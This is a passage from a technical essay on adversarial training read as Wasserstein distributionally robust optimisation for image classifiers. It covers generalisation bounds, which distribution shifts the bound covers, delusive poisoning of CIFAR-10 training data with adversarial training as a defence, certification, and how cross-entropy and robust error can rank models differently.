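where $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class of losses and tends to zero under suitable conditions. The same bound holds for $V(P_n)-V(P)$, so the sample value is unlikely to be much too high or much too low. Containment would give a bound in only one direction. Birrell and Shen also prove that the parameters that minimise the robust risk on the sample come close to minimising it on the population.

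With $B=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $t=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.00005, so the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on $D_n$. For a network flexible enough to fit its training set under attack, $D_n$ may be too large for the bound to be informative. The severe overfitting on CIFAR-10 suggests that $D_n$ is too large.

For classification, they prove a similar bound for adversaries that both move and reweight examples. It has an extra term $e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$ for each class $y$, where $p_y$ is the class's probability and $p_0$ is a chosen constant. If $p_0$ is below $p_y$, this term is Hoeffding's bound on the probability that the class's share of the sample is $p_0$ or lower. For a class with probability 0.1 and $p_0=0.05$, the term is $e^{-250}$ at $n=50{,}000$. An unequal split that would make the Wasserstein distance infinite therefore has almost no effect on this guarantee.

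Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk that a measurable probabilistic classifier can achieve. The first shows that the sample value of this minimum is approximately normal around its own mean, but does not establish how far that mean is from the population value. The second is centred on the population value, but applies only after smoothing.

Both theorems require a dual transport problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes if each has a density and a connected support, except in one degenerate case, where the solution is unique only up to a constant. Their proof also relies on the regularity of the transport cost, but the cost for an adversary with a fixed ε jumps from zero to infinity.

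The limiting variance includes covariances between classes, because a sample with more examples of one class has fewer of the others.

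## What adversarial training protects against on this reading

Adversarial risk is an upper bound on a model's expected loss under every distribution within $W_\infty$ distance ε of the nominal one. The bound applies whether the data changes because of an attacker, a new camera or a lossy image format. It stops being useful when many examples move farther than ε or change their labels.

### Shifts that the bound covers

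Strictly, the ball allows only an event of probability zero to break the limit of ε, but a small correction covers shifts in which nearly all examples obey it. Suppose some coupling of the nominal distribution $P$ with the new distribution $Q$ keeps the label and moves the input by at most ε, except on a share η of the mass. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(P)+\eta B.$$

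The probability mass that moves no farther than the norm bound allows contributes at most the adversarial risk. If the loss is at most $B$, the remaining mass contributes at most $B$ times its share of the total. For the zero-one loss, $B=1$, so the error can exceed the adversarial risk by at most the fraction of mass that moves farther than the bound.

For example, a camera sensor might add independent Gaussian noise to each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5/255, only about 0.03% of images have any value that changes by more than 8/255. If the standard deviation is 2/255, about 18% do, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by up to 18 percentage points. The actual accuracy would probably fall much less, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction.

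A change that a person would hardly notice can also be large in the maximum norm. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel next to a sharp edge white, which moves the photograph a distance of 1. However, the Wasserstein distance depends on the coupling with the smallest maximum distance, which need not pair each photograph with its own shifted copy. If the population contains every framing equally often, shifting all the photographs leaves the distribution unchanged.

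The choice of distance on inputs therefore determines what the ball covers. *Better Safe Than Sorry* reports an experiment on images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Standard networks learn the digit and ignore the photograph. When the test images had random digits, a VGG-16 network had 49.1% accuracy, and adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 in the maximum norm raised this only to 51.6%.

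Using a different distance raised it to 91.2%. This distance is zero if only the digit changes and infinite if the photograph changes at all, so the ball contains every distribution with the same photographs and labels, whatever the digits. Accuracy on images with the original digits fell from 99.9% to 91.3%, because the network could no longer rely on the digit, which was the easier cue.

### Shifts that it leaves out

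Under the label-preserving cost, a distribution with different class frequencies is infinitely far away. Suppose a classifier has an adversarial error of 10% on one class, which makes up 90% of examples, and 50% on the other. Its adversarial risk is 14%. If the two classes become equally common, the risk rises to 30%, although no input has changed. Reporting the adversarial risk of each class separately would address this, because the highest of these risks is an upper bound for any mix of the classes.

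The ball also excludes changes in the mix of subgroups within a class, such as daytime and night-time photographs of cars, if the subgroups are more than ε apart. Adversarial training may make such shifts more harmful because it can widen accuracy gaps between groups, as *Better Safe Than Sorry* acknowledges.

Even a few wrong labels usually put a distribution outside the ball too. If they change the class frequencies, the distance is infinite. If an annotator instead labels some cats as dogs and equally many dogs as cats, the frequencies stay the same and the distance is finite. But a coupling that keeps labels has to turn some pictures of cats into pictures of dogs, which normally takes moves much longer than ε. In either case, if 2% of labels are wrong, the correction above adds at most two percentage points to the bound on the error.

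A few large corruptions are the case in which the order $p$ matters most. Suppose 1% of examples move by 10ε, the rest stay where they are, and this is the cheapest coupling. The distances are then

$$W_\infty=10\varepsilon,\qquad W_2=\sqrt{0.01\times(10\varepsilon)^2}=\varepsilon,\qquad W_1=0.01\times10\varepsilon=0.1\varepsilon.$$

The new distribution is far outside the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, on the edge of the 2-Wasserstein ball and well inside the 1-Wasserstein ball. Its exclusion from the infinity-Wasserstein ball matters little for the zero-one loss, because 1% of examples can add at most one percentage point to the error. It can matter much more for an unbounded loss. It also matters if the average does not reflect what the user cares about, for example if the corrupted 1% are the images that require a car to brake.

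### Poisoned training data

The infinity-Wasserstein ball also gives a result about a different kind of attack. In a delusive attack, an adversary makes small changes to the training inputs and leaves the labels correct, so that a network trained on them does badly on clean data. Let $D$ be the clean distribution and $\hat D$ the poisoned one. *Better Safe Than Sorry* proves that if $W_\infty(D,\hat D)\le\varepsilon$, every classifier satisfies

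$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(\hat D,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ =\ R_\varepsilon(\hat D).$$

The Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so the clean distribution lies in the ball around the poisoned one. The expected loss under the clean distribution therefore can't exceed the largest expected loss in the ball. This proves the inequality, and the theorem on adversarial risk gives the equality. The learner can therefore reduce an upper bound on the ordinary risk without seeing any clean data.

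If the attacker moves each input by at most ε, the bound can be proved without the Wasserstein distance. Each clean input is within ε of its poisoned version, so its loss is at most the largest loss in the ε-ball around that version. Averaging over the examples shows that the clean risk is at most the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. The Wasserstein version is more general because it doesn't require knowing which clean example a poisoned one came from.

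The paper works through a model with Gaussian inputs that shows why ordinary training fails. The label is −1 or 1, one strong feature has the label as its mean, and many weak features have a mean of 0.01 times the label. All features are independent with standard deviation 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 per feature can reverse the sign of every weak mean. With 30,000 weak features, the paper's formulas and the margin formula for linear classifiers give these errors:

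| Linear classifier | Error on poisoned data | Adversarial error on poisoned data | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ordinary error on poisoned data | 2.3% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Lowest adversarial error on poisoned data | 15.9% | 16.4% | 15.9% |

The first classifier performs very well on the poisoned data because it combines thousands of weak features, all of which now point the wrong way. Its high adversarial error reveals the problem. The second classifier uses only the strong feature, which the attacker can barely affect. In both rows, the error on clean data is just below the theorem's bound.

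The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm for both attacker and defender. It compared standard training, training with random noise inside the ε-ball, and adversarial training with projected gradient descent. L2C, an earlier attack by Feng and co-authors, trains a second network to generate the changes. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

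| Change to the training images | Standard | Random noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Each image towards a wrong label | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Each image towards its correct label | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong label | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, towards the correct label | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
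| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

The last attack adds the same random noise to every image of a class and takes six seconds to prepare, compared with about five days for L2C. It reduces a standard network's accuracy to the level of random guessing among ten classes, apparently because the network learns the noise patterns, which are absent from the test images.

Adversarial training keeps accuracy between 83% and 87% under every attack. Training with random noise hardly helps in most cases, which fits the theorem, because the maximum loss over the ε-ball bounds the loss at the clean image, but the average loss doesn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between attacks mean little. When the data isn't poisoned, however, adversarial training is about nine points less accurate than standard training.

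### Limits of the poisoning bound

The bound is guaranteed only when the defender's radius is at least as large as the attacker's, and it gets looser as the defender's radius grows. In practice, smaller radii often worked better. When the attacker used a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best radius for the defender was about 0.4 against attacks that used one optimised pattern per class and about 0.25 against attacks that changed each image separately. A radius of about 0.1 removed much of the damage from random patterns. These attacks don't find the worst poisoned data set, so a defender who relied on the smaller radii would have no guaranteed protection against a stronger attack.

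A valid bound can still be high. In the earlier example, class 0 has points at −3 and −1, class 1 has points at 1 and 3, and ε is 1. If a poisoner moves both inner points to 0, the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data is 1/4. To reach it, a classifier has to give the whole interval from −1 to 1 the same label, so it misclassifies one of the two clean inner points. Its clean error is then exactly 1/4, although a threshold at 0 would separate the clean data perfectly.

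The theorem bounds ordinary risk on clean data and not adversarial risk. A defender who also expects attacks at test time can use the triangle inequality:

$$R_\varepsilon(D)\ \le\ R_{2\varepsilon}(\hat D).$$

This requires training at twice the radius, which usually costs more accuracy.

If the poisoner instead has a budget shared across examples, with $W_2(D,\hat D)\le\varepsilon$, the same symmetry argument shows that the clean risk is at most the 2-Wasserstein robust risk on the poisoned data. The adversarial risk may be lower than the clean risk in this case, so it can't serve as a bound. Neither result covers an attacker who changes labels. As the paper notes, they also don't cover one who exploits the order of the training examples, because a distribution has no order. If $\hat D$ is a finite sample, the theorem bounds the loss on the clean versions of the same examples, and a bound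 on the population risk must also account for sampling error.

### The ideal objective and the training loss

All these guarantees apply to the exact maximum of the loss over each ε-ball, which training only approximates with a gradient attack. In the poisoning experiments, this attack took seven steps of size ε/5 from a random starting point.

Let $\hat R_\varepsilon$ be the average loss that such an attack finds. The attacked examples are themselves a distribution in the ball, so $\hat R_\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the inner maximum. For poisoned data this gives two inequalities:

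$$\hat R_\varepsilon(\hat D)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\hat D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{D}[\ell]\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(\hat D).$$

The adversarial risk estimated with an attack, $\hat R_\varepsilon$, does not give a bound on the clean risk. It can be low because the network is robust or because the attack is weak, so a low training loss does not certify robustness.

Some networks defeat gradient attacks without being robust. If a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, its loss is constant between the rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack then stays at its starting point, even if a small change to the pixels would cross a threshold and cause an error.

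A certificate requires a lower bound on robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues explain that certification methods look for images that no permitted attack can turn into errors, and the share of images they find is such a bound. Their survey includes exact solvers, linear and semidefinite relaxations, and adding noise to the classifier's input. *Better Safe Than Sorry* suggests replacing gradient-based adversarial training with certified training to strengthen its guarantee.

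Certificates for single images, which prove that the nearest error is at least some distance away, also give bounds at finite $p$. Putting the certified distances into the knapsack problem gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. Take the earlier sample of ten examples, whose nearest errors are at distances 0.5, 1, ..., 5, and suppose a method certifies only half of each distance. With ε = 1, the certified distances give upper bounds of 40% at $p=\infty$ and 73% at $p=2$, while the true worst-case errors are 20% and 44%.

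### Cross-entropy and robust error can rank models differently

Even if the inner maximum were computed exactly, there would be a second gap, between the surrogate loss used in training, such as cross-entropy, and the robust error users usually care about, which is the worst-case misclassification probability. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about this gap, both for sample distributions, label-preserving transport and every order $p$ from 1 to infinity.

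Their first theorem describes the losses for which the gap never changes the ranking of two models. A loss ranks every pair of models as robust error does, on every sample and at every positive radius, if and only if it has the form

$$\ell(x,y;\theta)=b_y+a\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model misclassifies }(x,y)\},\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ may depend on the label but not on the model. The "if" part is short. No distribution in the ball changes the class frequencies, so the offsets always have the same mean, and the robust risk is a constant plus $a$ times the robust error.

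The "only if" part uses the fact that other losses distinguish between degrees of correctness or of error. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of examples and 0.4 on the rest. Its error is 10% and its mean cross-entropy is 0.10. Another model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every example. It makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.51. The proof extends such examples to positive radii by placing the data points far apart and keeping each model's scores constant around each point, so that the adversary can change little or nothing.

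The second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be. For a range of losses, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss, and for every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a sample and two models such that the model with the lower robust risk under the surrogate loss has a robust error as close to 1 as we like, while the other has a robust error of 0.

At $p=\infty$, the construction needs only one class of examples, placed on a line. 99% of the mass is at 0 and 1% is at 3ε. The first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 at ε and 0.999 everywhere else. The adversary can move the mass at 0 to ε, but the mass at 3ε is too far away. The second model gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 everywhere.

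| Model | Robust error | Robust cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, with one error at ε | 99% | 0.688 |
| Correct everywhere, barely | 0% | 0.691 |

For finite $p$, the proof puts all the mass at 0 and the single error at distance $\varepsilon\,(0.99)^{-1/p}$. Moving 99% of the mass there uses the whole budget, so the values in the table stay the same. The disagreement comes from the loss, so no choice of $p$ removes it.

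### What the construction means for trained networks

The construction doesn't require the artificial-looking model that errs at a single point. At $p=\infty$, a continuous model whose confidence dips below one half in a small neighbourhood of ε would give the same two values. The construction depends much more on the second model, which is right everywhere but with confidence close to one half.

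Scaling up a network's scores normally avoids this. Multiplying the second model's scores by 2,000 changes none of its predictions but lowers its cross-entropy from 0.691 to about 0.0003. More generally, suppose a continuous network classifies the whole ε-ball around every training example correctly. Its margin then has a positive minimum over these balls, so scaling up the output layer brings its adversarial cross-entropy as close to 0 as we like. If such a network is available and training finds the minimum, training will select neither of the two models in the table.

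A low enough robust cross-entropy also guarantees a low robust error. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, so for every model and every order $p$,

$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{robust cross-entropy}}{\log 2}.$$

A robust cross-entropy of 0.07 therefore implies a robust error of at most about 10%. In the table both values are near 0.69, where the bound is close to 100% and so almost uninformative. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of up to $\log 10\approx2.30$, so the two rankings can differ more.

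The theorems thus show that comparing models by their adversarial loss can mislead when that loss is not small. They do not show that adversarial training tends to produce a model with high robust error, or how often trained networks rank differently by adversarial loss than by robust error. Le and colleagues looked for examples by comparing a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18, at all three orders tested.

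They also found more extreme cases, in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had an error of 1 and the other had an error of 0, but the data set in those cases was a single image chosen to produce this result. All of these comparisons use finite lists of attacked images, so they show that the rankings differ under those attacks, but not that they differ for the exact robust risks.

### Whether the name fits

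A network that minimises adversarial risk minimises its worst expected loss over a set of distributions, which is the definition of distributionally robust optimization. The set doesn't have to be large, so on this reading adversarial training is already distributionally robust. The equality between adversarial risk and this worst-case loss extends a guarantee about attacks to small, harmless shifts, and it leads directly to the poisoning theorem.

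The objection to calling this distributional robustness is that every distribution in the ball comes from moving examples slightly. Someone who hears that a medical classifier is distributionally robust will probably expect it to work at another hospital. The ball may cover a slightly different scanner there, but not a different mix of patients or diseases. As the last section showed, it often doesn't even contain the population distribution that the training sample came from.

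The first reading is mathematically correct, but the objection better describes what a user should expect. A user learns little from the label "distributionally robust" without knowing the Wasserstein order $p$, the radius and the distance on inputs. Replacing $p=\infty$ with a finite $p$ would not by itself justify the broader expectation. At a radius of 8/255, a 2-Wasserstein adversary can move only 0.1% of the mass across a distance of 1, and a 1-Wasserstein adversary about 3%. Under the label-preserving cost, neither can change the class frequencies.

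### A limit for each input or a shared budget

The choice between the two adversaries depends on what limits the attacker. If the limit exists because a person might notice a change, it applies to each image separately, since leaving one image unchanged doesn't make a visible change to another less suspicious. Separate attackers, such as spammers who each disguise their own message, also can't pool their unused budgets.

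Another reason for a pointwise limit is that the label stays fixed when the input changes. If an adversary with a shared budget replaces an image of a cat with one of a truck, the label is still "cat", so the formula counts the correct answer, "truck", as an error. A pointwise limit prevents this as long as ε is small enough to preserve the correct label.

A shared budget suits an attacker who controls many inputs and is limited in the total change, or who must keep the average change too small to trigger an alarm. Staib and Jegelka argue for a shared budget because some examples are more susceptible than others. Bai and colleagues connect this threat model with performance on data from a different distribution, where a few inputs may change a lot and most hardly at all.

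One can also impose both limits, so that no input moves farther than some cap $r$ and the root mean square distance stays within ε. Under the zero-one loss, the cap removes from the knapsack problem every example whose nearest error is farther away than $r$. For the ten-example sample with $p=2$ and ε = 1, the worst-case error is 20% if $r=1$, 30% if $r=1.5$, 40% if $r=2$ and 44% for any cap of 2.5 or more. With $r=\varepsilon$, the root mean square limit has no additional effect, and the result is the ordinary adversarial risk. A cap somewhat above ε lets the attacker move some inputs farther than ε by moving others less, but not far enough to replace one image with another.
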